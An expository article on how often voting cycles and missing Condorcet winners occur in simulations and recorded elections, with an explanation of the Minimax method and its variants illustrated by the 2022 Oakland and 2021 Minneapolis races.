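In a close contest among n voters, the standard deviation of a candidate's vote share is 50/√n percentage points. That is 5 points with 100 voters, 1.6 with 1,000 and 0.5 with 10,000. The expected lead depends on the width of the strip in Potthoff's proof. If D is a candidate's distance from the centre and |GH| is the distance between the two candidates, the width is

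d = (D_H² − D_G²) / (2·|GH|)

If voters are drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in every direction, the expected vote share of the candidate nearer the centre is Φ(d), where d is the distance from the centre to the boundary between the two candidates' supporters. When d is small, this is about 50 + 40d percent. Suppose G and H stand on opposite sides of the centre, at distances of 1.0 and 1.1. Then d is 0.05 and G's expected share is 52 percent. H wins by chance about a third of the time with 100 voters, a tenth of the time with 1,000, and about 3 times in 100,000 with 10,000.

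Suppose A is nearest to the centre, then B, then C, so that A is expected to beat B, B to beat C and A to beat C. Chance can produce a cycle either by reversing only the contest between A and C or by reversing both of the others. Either way, A and C must be almost equally far from the centre, and so must B, because its distance is between theirs. A cycle therefore needs B's distance and C's both to nearly match A's, which takes two coincidences. The noise shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of voters, so the chance of each coincidence also shrinks like 1/√n and the chance of both shrinks like 1/n. Ten times as many voters should produce about a tenth as many cycles.

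This decline does not occur under impartial culture because the expected margin in every contest is zero, as if the three candidates were always equally far from the centre.

With an even number of voters, the probability of an exact tie should also fall as 1/n. Two candidates must be close enough for random variation to decide between them, which has a probability of order 1/√n, and their vote counts must then be exactly equal, which also has a probability of order 1/√n.

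### Checking the argument against a fitted model

In the 1980s, Samuel Merrill ran spatial simulations, mainly to study how often various methods elect the Condorcet winner. He drew positions from normal distributions and varied the number of candidates, the number of issues, the correlation between issues and how widely the candidates were spread relative to the voters. He did not fit his model to ballots. In a 2012 study, the economists Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann fitted twelve models to three-candidate rankings from actual elections and surveys. A spatial model with normally distributed voters matched the data far better than any of the others.

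They then simulated a million elections for each size of electorate. Under the spatial model, about 5 percent of elections had no Condorcet winner with 100 voters, 0.5 percent with 1,000 and 0.06 percent with 10,000. The rate fell roughly tenfold at each step, as expected from the argument. Song's *Three Empirical Analyses of Voting* (2022) reports the rate for 1,000 voters as 0.53 percent, compared with 12.45 percent under impartial culture.

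These figures almost certainly include ties. Under impartial culture, elections with three candidates produce cycles at most 8.77 percent of the time. With 1,000 voters, ties add about 3.8 points according to the formula for even electorates, which brings the total to roughly the study's 12.45 percent. The 5, 0.5 and 0.06 percent are therefore the shares of elections without a Condorcet winner, and only some of those elections have cycles.

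Later simulations in *How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?* (Plassmann and Tideman, 2014) make it possible to separate the two because they include electorates with one extra voter. They also use a million elections for each electorate size. The table shows the percentage of elections without a Condorcet winner.

| Voters (even) | No Condorcet winner | Voters (odd) | No Condorcet winner |
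|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.60 | 11 | 2.79 |
| 20 | 14.10 | 21 | 1.82 |
| 50 | 5.99 | 51 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 3.06 | 101 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.38 | 1,001 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 10,001 | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.09 | 1,000,001 | 0.09 |

In the columns with an odd number of voters, every election without a Condorcet winner has a cycle. Comparing 100 voters with 101 suggests that about five sixths of such elections with 100 voters are due to ties. With 101 voters, cycles occur in under half a percent of elections, compared with 8.69 percent under impartial culture.

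The odd columns, however, level off at about 0.085 percent, or one election in 1,200, instead of falling to zero. This is because the 2014 version does not treat voters as independent. Plassmann and Tideman found that ballots in actual elections varied more than independent draws would, so they added variance that does not disappear as the electorate grows. With the value they fitted, n voters produce as much random variation in the vote shares as 331n/(330 + n) independent voters would. That is 78 for an electorate of 101, 249 for an electorate of 1,001, and never more than 331 for an electorate of any size.

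The perpendicular bisectors between three candidates meet at one point, equally far from all three. The closer this point is to the centre of the voters, the closer the election is to a three-way tie. Plassmann and Tideman fitted a probability distribution to the distance between this point and the centre. For small r, their distribution makes the chance of a distance below r proportional to r^2.46. Points scattered smoothly over a plane would give r², corresponding to the two coincidences in the argument above. Since the relevant r shrinks like 1/√n, the cycle rate should fall like n^−1.23 in this model, slightly faster than 1/n. Starting from the limit of 0.085 percent and using the effective numbers of voters, this predicts cycle rates of 0.12 percent for 1,001 voters and 0.51 percent for 101. The simulations gave 0.12 and 0.48 percent.

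The agreement shows that the argument explains the model, but not whether the model describes elections. Plassmann and Tideman cite work that rejects the spatial model as an account of how voters choose, and they use it only because its simulated ballots resemble observed ones. They had also fitted it only for three candidates.

### The McKelvey–Schofield theorem

A theorem that Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 seems to contradict this. If voters judge options by distance in two or more dimensions, and every point loses to some other point, then a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. Someone who controls the order of votes could start at the centre, propose a series of alternatives that each beat the last, and end at an extreme position that almost nobody likes. Norman Schofield extended the result to more general preferences. People often take McKelvey's theorem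 to mean that cycles are everywhere in two-dimensional politics.

The condition that no point is unbeaten is easy to meet. Suppose three voters are at the corners of a triangle. Any proposal is off the line through at least one side, and moving it straight towards that line brings it closer to the two voters on the line, who will both vote for the change. A larger odd number of voters scattered at random over a plane will also almost always have no unbeaten point.

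But the theorem concerns a continuum of options, any of which can enter the contest. An election has a few candidates with fixed positions, and a cycle occurs only if they have the right combination of positions. How restrictive this condition is depends on the size of the yolk. A median line has at most half the voters on each side, and the yolk is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. If the electorate were perfectly symmetric, all the median lines would meet at one point and the yolk's radius would be zero.

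Suppose the yolk has radius r, and let D_X and D_Y be the distances of candidates X and Y from its centre. If D_Y is more than 2r greater than D_X, then X beats Y. The distance from the yolk's centre to the perpendicular bisector between X and Y is (D_Y² − D_X²)/(2·|XY|). Since |XY| cannot exceed D_X + D_Y, this distance is at least (D_Y − D_X)/2, which is more than r. The median line parallel to the bisector is within r of the centre, so it lies on X's side of the bisector. A majority of the voters are on that median line or on the side of it away from the bisector, and all of them prefer X.

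So a winning alternative can be at most 2r farther from the centre than the one it beats. In a cycle of three candidates, no two candidates' distances from the centre can differ by more than 4r. In McKelvey's sequence of votes, each step moves outward by at most 2r, so an agenda-setter needs many steps to get far when the yolk is small. *On the Size and Location of the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games* (Miller and Godfrey, 2008) cites Craig Tovey's result that the yolk's expected radius shrinks to zero as the number of voters grows, if their positions are drawn at random from a centred continuous distribution.

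The theorem and the simulations are therefore compatible. In a large symmetric electorate, cycles through the whole space still exist, but they involve either very long chains of options or options almost equally far from the centre, so three candidates at random positions rarely form one.

### Lopsided electorates and differing priorities

The 1/n argument relies on a symmetric distribution of voters. Without that symmetry, the yolk's radius can stay above zero however many voters there are, and the cycle rate can level off above zero. If a third of the electorate is clustered tightly around the position of each of the three voters in the two-dimensional example, A still beats B, B still beats C and C still beats A, each by about two to one, whether there are 3,000 voters or 3 billion.

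That example needs both an unusual electorate and carefully placed candidates. Small departures from symmetry are enough to make some cycles possible, as Potthoff notes, but only for a small range of candidate positions. The chance of a cycle in an actual election depends on how far the electorate is from symmetric and how likely the candidates are to take positions that produce one.

Cycles can also occur in a symmetric electorate if voters disagree about which issues matter. Potthoff's proof assumes that all voters give the issues the same relative weights. They may all give taxes twice the weight of immigration, because that only stretches one axis. To show what happens without this assumption, Potthoff spreads an infinite electorate evenly over a square running from −10 to 10 on both issues, and places A at (1, 7), B at (3, −7) and C at (−9, 5). If every voter gives both issues equal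 weight, A beats both rivals because it is nearest to the centre. Now suppose that half the voters at every point care only about the first issue and the other half only about the second. The table shows the percentage of each group that prefers the first-named candidate.

| Contest | Voters who care about issue 1 | Voters who care about issue 2 | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60 | 50 | 55 |
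| B over C | 65 | 45 | 55 |
| C over A | 30 | 80 | 55 |

Each group votes along a single line, so neither has a cycle on its own, but adding their votes together produces one. All three matchups in the cycle are decided 55 to 45. Adding voters cannot remove the cycle, because the electorate is already infinite.

Potthoff admits that such examples were hard to construct, that some depend on thin margins, and that most have voters who care entirely or almost entirely about one issue. The cycle remains if voters give the other issue a little weight. Potthoff suggests that cycles may be more frequent where voters' priorities differ more, but the examples show only that such cycles can occur, not how often.

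### Truncated ballots

The median voter theorem also needs complete ballots. Suppose A, B and C stand from left to right on a line, and 100 voters are divided as follows.

| Voters | Full ranking | Ballot cast |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ABC | ABC |
| 15 | ABC | A only |
| 8 | BAC | BAC |
| 12 | BCA | BCA |
| 15 | CBA | CBA |
| 25 | CBA | C only |

If everyone had cast a full ranking, the centrist B would have beaten each rival by 60 to 40. On the ballots cast, A beats B by 40 to 35, B beats C by 45 to 40, and C beats A by 52 to 48. The 25 voters who listed only C prefer B to A, and the 15 who listed only A prefer B to C, but they left these preferences off their ballots. Truncation of this kind depends on the voters' positions, not on chance, so the cycle would remain if every group were a million times larger.

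In *Disagreement of Counting Methods in Simulated Ranked Preference Elections*, Calia and Sivek simulated truncated ballots in two and three dimensions. Each voter left out any candidate more than twice as far away as the nearest one. They ran 1,000 elections for each setting, and the table shows the percentage without a Condorcet winner.

| Candidates | Dimensions | 100 voters | 1,000 voters | 10,000 voters |
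|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 2 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 3 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Every rate is far below the impartial culture rates of 17.5 percent for four candidates and 31.5 percent for six. With only 1,000 runs, 0.1 percent is a single election, so the smallest figures are very rough. Even so, the row for six candidates in two dimensions does not fit the 1/n rule. Starting from 5.1 percent, the rule predicts about 0.05 percent with 10,000 voters, or one election in 2,000, but Calia and Sivek found cycles in nine of 1,000. Truncation is a likely reason, though their voter distribution may also have been asymmetric.

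Cycles were less common in three dimensions than in two in five of the six comparisons, and equally common in the other. This is surprising, since extra dimensions might seem to allow more cycles. Truncation may explain this too, because with more dimensions a voter's distances to different candidates tend to be more alike, so fewer candidates are twice as far away as the nearest and fewer ballots are cut short.

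Calia and Sivek also simulated elections in which voters partly favour candidates who are more extreme on their own side of an issue, with some random variation. In one version, with 5 candidates and 500 voters, each voter had a 20 percent chance of ranking every candidate, and 12.4 percent of elections had no Condorcet winner. In another version, with varying numbers of voters and candidates, the rate was 0.3 percent. The two versions differ in several other settings, so the gap cannot be attributed to incomplete rankings alone.

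Two studies from 2026 set the amount of truncation by looking at American ranked ballots. McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, used a survey in which more than 50,000 Americans answered questions about their politics. For every state, they placed 100,001 simulated voters on a line in proportion to how respondents described themselves, from very liberal to very conservative. They also made a second, more polarised version of each electorate by moving self-described moderates towards the party they leaned to. In each election, three or four randomly chosen voters became the candidates. They then ran 100,000 elections for each combination of state, electorate, number of candidates and one of six models of voter behaviour:

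- Everyone casts a complete and accurate ballot.
- Voters leave out candidates beyond a certain distance, chosen so that about a third of them list only one.
- Voters cut their ballots short at random, at similar rates.
- Voters stay home if no candidate is near them.
- Each voter misjudges the candidates' positions by a random amount.
- Distance-based truncation, abstention and misjudgement all occur together.

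More than 99 percent of all these elections had a Condorcet winner. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the median voter theorem guarantees a Condorcet winner in the first model, and only a tie can prevent one in the fourth. Cycles can arise only where voters truncate their rankings or misjudge the candidates. Since the six models contributed equal numbers of elections, nearly 6 percent of the elections in one model could lack a Condorcet winner even though just under 1 percent do overall.

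Truncation had a larger effect on who the Condorcet winner was than on whether there was one. With complete, accurate ballots, the winner is always the candidate nearest the median voter. With truncated ballots, a centrist loses the support of voters on both wings who list only their favourite, as B did in the example above. In three-candidate elections with Alaska's polarised electorate, the average distance between the median voter and the winner rose from 0.118 to 0.151 when all three departures from ideal voting were present, on a line of length 1. (McCune and colleagues used Minimax as their Condorcet method.)

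McCune and Wilson also simulated elections with two dimensions and lopsided electorates. For each of many distributions of voters, they ran 100,000 three-candidate elections with 4,001 voters. Some distributions had a single peak, some had two equal camps, and some had camps of 60 and 40 percent. The camps ranged from sharply separated to overlapping. They ran every distribution once with complete ballots and once with a 35 percent chance that each voter would list only one candidate. Again, more than 99 percent of the simulated elections had a Condorcet winner. This pooled figure includes the one-dimensional elections with complete ballots, which cannot have cycles, so we can't infer from it the rate for elections with two dimensions, unequal camps and truncated ballots, the combination most likely to produce cycles.

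## Cycles in recorded ballots as a check on the models

For a large electorate and three candidates, impartial culture gives about a hundred times as many cycles as the spatial model that Plassmann and Tideman fitted to real ballots, so real elections can help researchers decide between the two models. Several countries and some online polling services publish ranked ballots from their elections and polls. Researchers can check these for a Condorcet winner, as they would in a simulation.

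### Public elections

Todd and Volić (2026) did this in *BallotRank* for three large collections of political elections. The last column gives the rate that impartial culture would produce with the average number of candidates.

| Collection | Elections | Average candidates | Average voters | No Condorcet winner | Impartial culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 2 (0.4%) | 25% |
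| Scotland | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 14 (1.3%) | 37% |
| Australia | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 0 | 32% |

The American collection has 510 local, state and federal elections and 28 officer elections of the American Psychological Association. Its two exceptions are a Minneapolis council race in 2021 and an Oakland school board race in 2022. The Scottish collection includes nearly every council election from 2012, 2017 and 2022. The Australian collection consists of mayoral and state legislative elections in New South Wales and Victoria.

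If these voters had ranked candidates at random, as impartial culture assumes, about 135 of the American elections, 395 of the Scottish and 103 of the Australian would have had no Condorcet winner. The differences from the recorded counts are too large to be due to chance. With this many candidates, impartial anonymous culture gives nearly the same rates as impartial culture, so it fits the recorded ballots just as badly.

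The counts are too small to estimate the true rates precisely, however. An election type with a true rate of 0.9 percent would produce no cases in 328 elections about one time in twenty. One probable Australian cycle falls just outside the collection. In the Victorian seat of Prahran in 2014, the Greens beat the Liberals by fewer than 300 votes, and the Liberals would have beaten Labor by 25. Nobody counted Labor against the Greens, but voting patterns in other seats suggest that Labor would have won.

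Other researchers have found similar rates. Calia, Conigliari and colleagues, in *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections*, found a Condorcet winner in 99.6 percent of 452 political elections for a single seat. Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025), in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, found no Condorcet winner in 2 of 458 American elections and 1 of 364 political elections from PrefLib, a public library of ranked ballots. These collections overlap, so the results are not independent.

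The Scottish rate is the highest of the three. Scottish contests have more candidates and smaller electorates, and both should produce more cycles. Most of these contests also fill three or four seats, and McCune and Wilson point out that parties often run several candidates in such contests. Many voters rank nobody outside their own party, so a small share of the ballots can settle the contest between two candidates of the same party, which leaves more room for narrow margins and ties. Same-party candidates don't explain every cycle, though. In Aberdeenshire's West Garioch ward in 2022, all eight candidates were from different parties or independent, and the top three still formed a cycle. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) reports a similar rate, with no Condorcet winner in 13 of 1,171 elections, most of them multi-seat.

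Some of the 14 Scottish cases may not be cycles. Two end in a tie under Minimax, which is much more likely to result from a head-to-head tie between two leading candidates than from a cycle in which two candidates had equal worst defeats.

Calia and Sivek's simulations with truncated ballots come close to the Scottish rate when there are six candidates and two issues. The simulated rates are much lower with three issues, so the agreement depends on the number of issues assumed, which the Scottish ballots do not show.

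### Three candidates at a time

Plassmann and Tideman's fitted model covers only three candidates, but most real elections have more. To make the two comparable, researchers take three candidates at a time from the rankings and ignore the rest. The table shows how often such triples form a cycle.

| Source | Whom or what people ranked | People per triple | Triples with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
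| Electoral Reform Society ballots | Candidates | 350 to 1,957 | 0.7% |
| American National Election Studies | Politicians | 759 to 2,521 | 0.4% |
| German Politbarometer surveys | Politicians | 930 on average | 0.11% |
| Netflix ratings | Films | more than 350 | 0.04% to 0.06% |

The first two rows are from Tideman and Plassmann's 2012 study, which used 883 triples from 84 elections. The Electoral Reform Society, a British organisation, supplied the ballots. Impartial culture would produce at least 77 cycles in these triples, but the study found about 6. Tideman and Plassmann's spatial model gives similar rates to those observed for 1,000 voters, but this is a weak test because they fitted the model to these same sources.

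The German surveys are a better check on the models. *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle* (Song, 2021) uses 1,022 surveys from 1977 to 2019 in which respondents scored politicians from −5 to 5. Among 181,579 triples of politicians, 206 formed a cycle. That is 0.11 percent, close to the 0.12 percent that Plassmann and Tideman's 2014 simulations gave for 1,001 voters. The close match must be partly luck, since triples from one survey share respondents and politicians, and the 206 include cases with a tie.

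Song also found a reason for the low rate. Among 41,512 pairs of politicians with different median scores, the one with the lower median won the head-to-head contest in only 213, and the medians in those 213 pairs never differed by more than one point. If the politician with the higher general standing wins nearly every contest, a cycle can arise only among politicians whose standing is almost equal. Impartial culture has no such differences in standing, because it makes all candidates equally popular on average.

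The Netflix figures, which Song takes from a 2011 study by Mattei, are even lower. They are probably less relevant to politics, because people mostly watch and rate films they expect to like.

Even if few triples form cycles, many elections can contain one, because each election has many triples. The German surveys averaged 10.6 politicians and about 178 triples each, with about one cycle for every five surveys. Many of these cycles may have been among politicians who had no chance of coming first. Still, elections can lack a Condorcet winner much more often than triples form cycles. Calia and colleagues processed 69 elections that Tideman had collected from trade unions and similar bodies, and 3 of them (4.3 percent) had no Condorcet winner.

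### National electorates

*On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) covers 253 national elections in 59 countries. National elections rarely use ranked ballots, so the paper converts survey ratings into rankings. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and the average survey had about 1,730 respondents. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle at the top, and of the 41 presidential elections, only Peru's in 2011 did. That cycle disappeared when the respondents were weighted to correct for groups the survey had under-represented.

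A close contest in a survey might have gone the other way in the full electorate. To allow for this, Barbaro and Kurella drew 10,000 new samples from each survey's respondents, with replacement. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, none of the 10,000 samples had a cycle. In the survey for the 2013 German election, the Christian Democrats beat the Social Democrats by only 799 respondents to 772, and the Social Democrats were the Condorcet winner in about a quarter of the new samples. Every new sample still had a Condorcet winner, because both parties were far ahead of the Greens.

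Close margins among all three leading parties are more dangerous. In the Netherlands in 2017, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the left-wing GroenLinks by 376 to 368. If both results were reversed, there would be a cycle. The most direct way to reverse both would be to add voters who rank GroenLinks first, VVD second and D66 last, and only 50 of the 938 respondents had that ranking, because few people put the centrist party below both of the others. (A cycle would also occur if GroenLinks overtook D66 and nothing else changed, a route that Barbaro and Kurella mention but do not analyse.)

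These surveys also contain direct evidence against random rankings. For 1,422 of 1,429 parties and candidates, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that respondents were equally likely to put them in any position. Respondents gave lower ratings to parties farther from them on a left–right scale. But one dimension was rarely enough to account for the ratings. About half of the elections needed three dimensions, and another third needed two. The median voter theorem therefore cannot explain why cycles were so rare. The results fit the argument that a large, roughly symmetric electorate seldom produces cycles even when there are several issues.

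### Small polls with many options

The Condorcet Internet Voting Service lets anyone set up a ranked poll online, for example to choose a book or a meeting place. Todd and Volić found no Condorcet winner in 26.4 percent of its 22,309 usable polls, about 70 times the rate in the American elections. Ding and colleagues found none in 6,050 of 22,477 polls, or 26.9 percent.

Ding and colleagues found an average of 26.7 votes and 9.8 options per poll, while Todd and Volić found an average of 33 votes and 9 options among polls with a Condorcet winner. Together, these averages imply that polls without a Condorcet winner averaged only about 10 votes and 12 options. Having more options than voters makes a poll very different from an election for mayor.

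Andrew Myers, who runs the service, sorted 10,354 of its nonpolitical polls by number of votes. He found cycles in 17 percent of the polls with at least 10 votes, 2.1 percent of those with at least 100, and 1.2 percent of those with at least 300. Under impartial culture, the rate should be at least about 8.7 percent in polls with at least 100 votes and three options. The observed 2.1 percent is therefore strong evidence against the model, even if larger polls tend to have fewer options.

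The decline also helps in choosing between spatial models. If voters are independent draws from a symmetric distribution, the cycle rate should be about a third as high in polls three times as large. In Myers's polls, it fell by less than half between 100 votes and 300. This is expected if the rate levels off, as it does in Plassmann and Tideman's 2014 model and as it can with lopsided electorates or incomplete rankings. The comparison is rough, because Myers's groups overlap and polls with hundreds of votes may be about different subjects than smaller ones.

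Ties account for much of the high rate in the smallest polls. On the Stable Voting website, another online service, 205 of 974 polls (21 percent) had no Condorcet winner. The polls averaged 8.8 voters and 4.8 candidates. Impartial culture gives a similar rate for five candidates if the number of voters is small and odd. But Plassmann and Tideman's spatial model can also produce such rates when the number of voters is small and even, because ties are then common. Since real polls have both even and odd numbers of voters, their overall rate cannot be used to determine which model is right without separating the ties from the cycles.

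Boehmer and Schaar (2023), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, built elections with 30 voters and 15 candidates from sources such as sports results, music charts and university rankings, where a "voter" might be one race or one day's chart. One candidate beat every rival in 86 percent of these elections, and in another 8 percent at least one candidate was unbeaten but tied with a rival. In the remaining 6 percent, every candidate lost to at least one other. Under impartial culture, about 40 percent of large elections with 15 candidates would have a Condorcet winner.

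Small electorates do not always have high rates of cycles. About 30 sportswriters vote on a Major League Baseball award, but Calia and colleagues found only two sets of ballots without a Condorcet winner among the 77 they studied. They think the writers are pushed towards a consensus because they follow the same season and statistics and their ballots are public. Cycles are less likely when voters agree more about which candidates are good.

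### Why published cases show a higher rate

Adrian van Deemen's survey, *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet’s paradox* (2014), reports a much higher rate of cycles than any large collection of public elections. It covers 265 elections from several dozen studies published since the 1950s, and 25 of the elections (9.4 percent) had a cycle. The similarity to the 8.77 percent of impartial culture is a coincidence, because the studies mixed small bodies such as parliaments with large electorates, and their elections did not all have three candidates.

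The sample was also biased towards cycles, because researchers are more likely to publish an election that has one. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, reported a cycle in a poll about whom Danish voters wanted as prime minister, and presented it as the first real example from a large electorate. A poll with a Condorcet winner would probably not have led to an article. Suppose 1 percent of 1,000 elections have cycles, and researchers publish all 10 of those but only a tenth of the other 990. The literature would then contain 109 elections, and 9.2 percent of them would have cycles.

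Some older cases also depend on guesses about how legislators would have ranked options they never voted on together. Van Deemen concluded that the practical importance of the paradox was "still unsettled". Large collections of ballots published since then have mostly settled it for public elections, because they include every election whose ballots were released, not just the interesting ones.

### What recorded ballots leave out

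Voters' preferences may contain a cycle even when their ballots do not. Suppose 35 voters prefer A to B to C, 33 prefer B to C to A, and 32 prefer C to A to B. If everyone ranks all three candidates, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by about two to one. If everyone lists only a first choice, A beats B by 35 to 33 and C by 35 to 32, so there is no cycle. Cycles are impossible when every ballot lists only one candidate, because the head-to-head results then follow the order of first-place votes.

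Across 430 sets of ballots from single-seat elections, Calia and colleagues found that 41.8 percent of voters ranked only one candidate and 26.4 percent filled their ballots. Leaving candidates unranked can also create a cycle, as in the earlier example with a centrist candidate, so we cannot simply adjust the observed rate of cycles upwards.

The national surveys are less exposed to this problem because most respondents rated several parties. Where a rating was missing, Barbaro and Kurella first put the party last, then repeated the analysis with the median rating that other respondents gave it, and cycles were no more common. However, many respondents give two parties the same score, and nobody knows which one they would have ranked higher.

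Tactical voting is harder to check. The American, Scottish and Australian voters filled in their ballots for instant runoff or its multi-seat version, which count a lower choice only after the candidates ranked above it have been elected or eliminated. A Condorcet method uses every ranking at once, which would give voters different reasons to misreport their preferences. The recorded ballots cannot show how often cycles would occur if voters responded to those incentives.

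### Which model suits which election

For public elections with thousands of voters and a handful of serious candidates, the evidence clearly favours spatial models. Short ballots could hide some cycles in these elections, but the surveys of national electorates, which have fuller rankings, contain even fewer. The evidence does not single out one spatial model, because true cycle rates of 0.1 percent and 0.5 percent would both probably produce only a few cases in several hundred elections. It also does not establish that voters choose by distance, because cycles would be rare in any model where candidates differ in general standing and voters who agree on one comparison tend to agree on others.

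For a committee or an online poll with ten voters and a dozen options, a rate of 20 percent or more without a Condorcet winner is realistic. Impartial culture comes closer to this rate than to the rate for public elections, but it still overestimates it when there are many options. With 25 voters and ten options, it gives 47.5 percent, compared with about 26 percent in the internet polls. Simulations of such groups should use their actual sizes, including even numbers, because a model that always has 101 or 4,001 voters leaves out the ties that small groups often face.

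## Minimax: electing the candidate with the smallest worst defeat

Minimax elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, so it can choose a winner even when every candidate loses to another candidate. Paul Simpson published the method in 1969 and Gerald Kramer in 1977, and some authors call it the Simpson–Kramer rule or maximin. The Condorcet Internet Voting Service, which hosted most of the small polls described earlier, made minimax its default in 2017.

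Each candidate X gets a score, and the lowest score wins:

Score(X) = the largest value of Margin(Y, X) among all rivals Y

In practice this takes three steps:

1. For every pair of candidates, count the voters who rank each one above the other and subtract to get the margin.
2. For each candidate, find the contest they lost by the most.
3. Elect the candidate for whom that loss is smallest.

A Condorcet winner always has the lowest score. Every rival's margin over a Condorcet winner is negative, so the winner's score is negative too. Every other candidate has lost to the Condorcet winner, so their scores are positive. In the 21-voter example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, C scores −1, B scores 1, A scores 5 and D scores 21.

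When three candidates form a cycle, Minimax in effect ignores the narrowest of the three majorities. Condorcet proposed this in 1785, as Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) point out in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, though he was vague about what to do with four or more candidates. He thought larger majorities were more likely to be right, so he discarded the smallest. In his 60-voter election, that was A's 6-vote win over B. That leaves B ahead of C and C ahead of A, so B is elected.

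A's supporters can object that a majority preferred A to B. But any winner of a cycle would face a similar objection, and Minimax picks the candidate for whom the objecting majority is smallest.

### The Oakland school board election

One of the two American elections without a Condorcet winner in Todd and Volić's collection was for a school board seat in Oakland, California, in November 2022. The candidates were Mike Hutchinson, Pecolia Manigo and Nick Resnick. Todd and Volić report these margins.

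| Candidate | Beats | Loses to | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutchinson | Resnick by 299 | Manigo by 46 | 46 |
| Resnick | Manigo by 557 | Hutchinson by 299 | 299 |
| Manigo | Hutchinson by 46 | Resnick by 557 | 557 |

Minimax elects Hutchinson. Instant runoff, the method Oakland used, also elected Hutchinson, although the county first declared Resnick the winner because its software mishandled ballots with a blank or a write-in candidate in first place. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (McCune, 2023) reports slightly different margins of 256, 599 and 48, probably because the counts differ in how they treat ballots that skip a ranking or give two candidates the same one. The margins fall in the same order, so Minimax elects Hutchinson with either set of margins.

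We can also use a candidate's score to work out how many extra ballots they would need to become the Condorcet winner. Each new voter who ranks Hutchinson first improves all of his margins by one. With 47 such voters, his 46-vote loss to Manigo becomes a one-vote win, and he is the Condorcet winner. Resnick would need 300 new voters and Manigo 558. In general, a candidate who is not the Condorcet winner needs one more ballot than their score, because no single ballot can improve a margin by more than one. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (Holliday and Pacuit 2023) therefore describes a Minimax winner as the candidate closest to being a Condorcet winner.

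The number of defeats doesn't affect this calculation, which causes most of the method's weaknesses. A candidate who lost ten contests by 46 votes each would also need only 47 new ballots, because each one counts in all ten contests.

### Three ways to measure a defeat

The score above uses margins, but there are two other ways to measure how badly X lost to Y:

- Margins: the number of voters who rank Y above X, minus the number who rank X above Y.
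- Winning votes: the number of voters who rank Y above X, counted only if Y won the contest.
- Raw opposition: the number of voters who rank Y above X, whether or not Y won.

If all n voters rank every candidate, the three measures elect the same candidate. The voters who rank Y above X then number

(n + Margin(Y, X)) / 2

so a larger margin always goes with a larger number of votes. In Condorcet's example, the margins of 6, 10 and 24 correspond to 33, 35 and 42 votes out of 60. *Minimax* in a paper about complete ballots can therefore mean any of the three. *On the reversal bias of the Minimax social choice correspondence* (2015), for example, defines the method by raw opposition.

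With truncated ballots, n in this formula becomes the number of voters who ranked at least one of the two candidates, which differs from contest to contest. A lopsided contest that few voters took part in can then have fewer winning votes than a close one that nearly everyone did.

This happened in the other American election without a Condorcet winner, the 2021 race for the Ward 2 seat on the Minneapolis city council. *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election* (McCune and McCune, 2021) gives the ballots after removing two weak candidates. Each row of the table shows whom one candidate's supporters ranked next.

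| First choice | Gordon next | Arab next | Worlobah next | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cam Gordon | – | 801 | 1,177 | 822 |
| Yusra Arab | 908 | – | 756 | 1,572 |
| Robin Worlobah | 1,299 | 1,088 | – | 492 |

Arab beats Gordon by 4,324 to 4,099, Gordon beats Worlobah by 3,708 to 3,635, and Worlobah beats Arab by 4,056 to 4,037. The next table gives each candidate's worst result by each measure, and the candidate with the lowest number in a column wins by that measure.

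| Candidate | Margins | Winning votes | Raw opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab | 19 | 4,056 | 4,099 |
| Worlobah | 73 | 3,708 | 4,037 |
| Gordon | 225 | 4,324 | 4,324 |

Minimax elects Arab when defeats are measured by margins. With winning votes or raw opposition it elects Worlobah, who also won the actual election under instant runoff. The results differ because 1,572 voters ranked Arab but neither of the other two, so they added no votes against Worlobah in the contest between Gordon and Worlobah. If half of them had ranked Gordon second and half Worlobah, the margin between the two would still have been 73, but Gordon would have had 4,494 votes against Worlobah, and minimax with winning votes would have elected Arab.

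The choice of measure would have made no difference in Oakland. McCune counts at most 11,370 votes against Hutchinson in a contest he lost, compared with 12,352 against Manigo and 12,421 against Resnick. Hutchinson also has the lowest raw opposition.

Researchers do not always state whether they measure defeats by margins or by winning votes. Todd and Volić list Worlobah as the Minimax winner in Minneapolis, although Arab has the smallest defeat in their table of margins. They also list Flanagan as the Minimax winner in Glasgow's Govan ward in 2007, where Ding and colleagues found that margins elect Dornan and winning votes elect Flanagan. Todd and Volić's software probably used winning votes.

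More seriously, raw opposition can fail to elect a Condorcet winner. Suppose 40 voters rank ACB, 15 rank CAB, 10 rank CBA and 35 list only B. A beats B by 55 to 45 and C by 40 to 25, so A is the Condorcet winner. But at most 40 voters oppose C in any contest, while 45 oppose A in the contest with B, so raw opposition elects C. A method that uses this measure is Condorcet-consistent only if it checks for a Condorcet winner first. This cannot happen with complete ballots, because fewer than half the voters oppose a Condorcet winner in every contest, and more than half oppose each other candidate in at least one.

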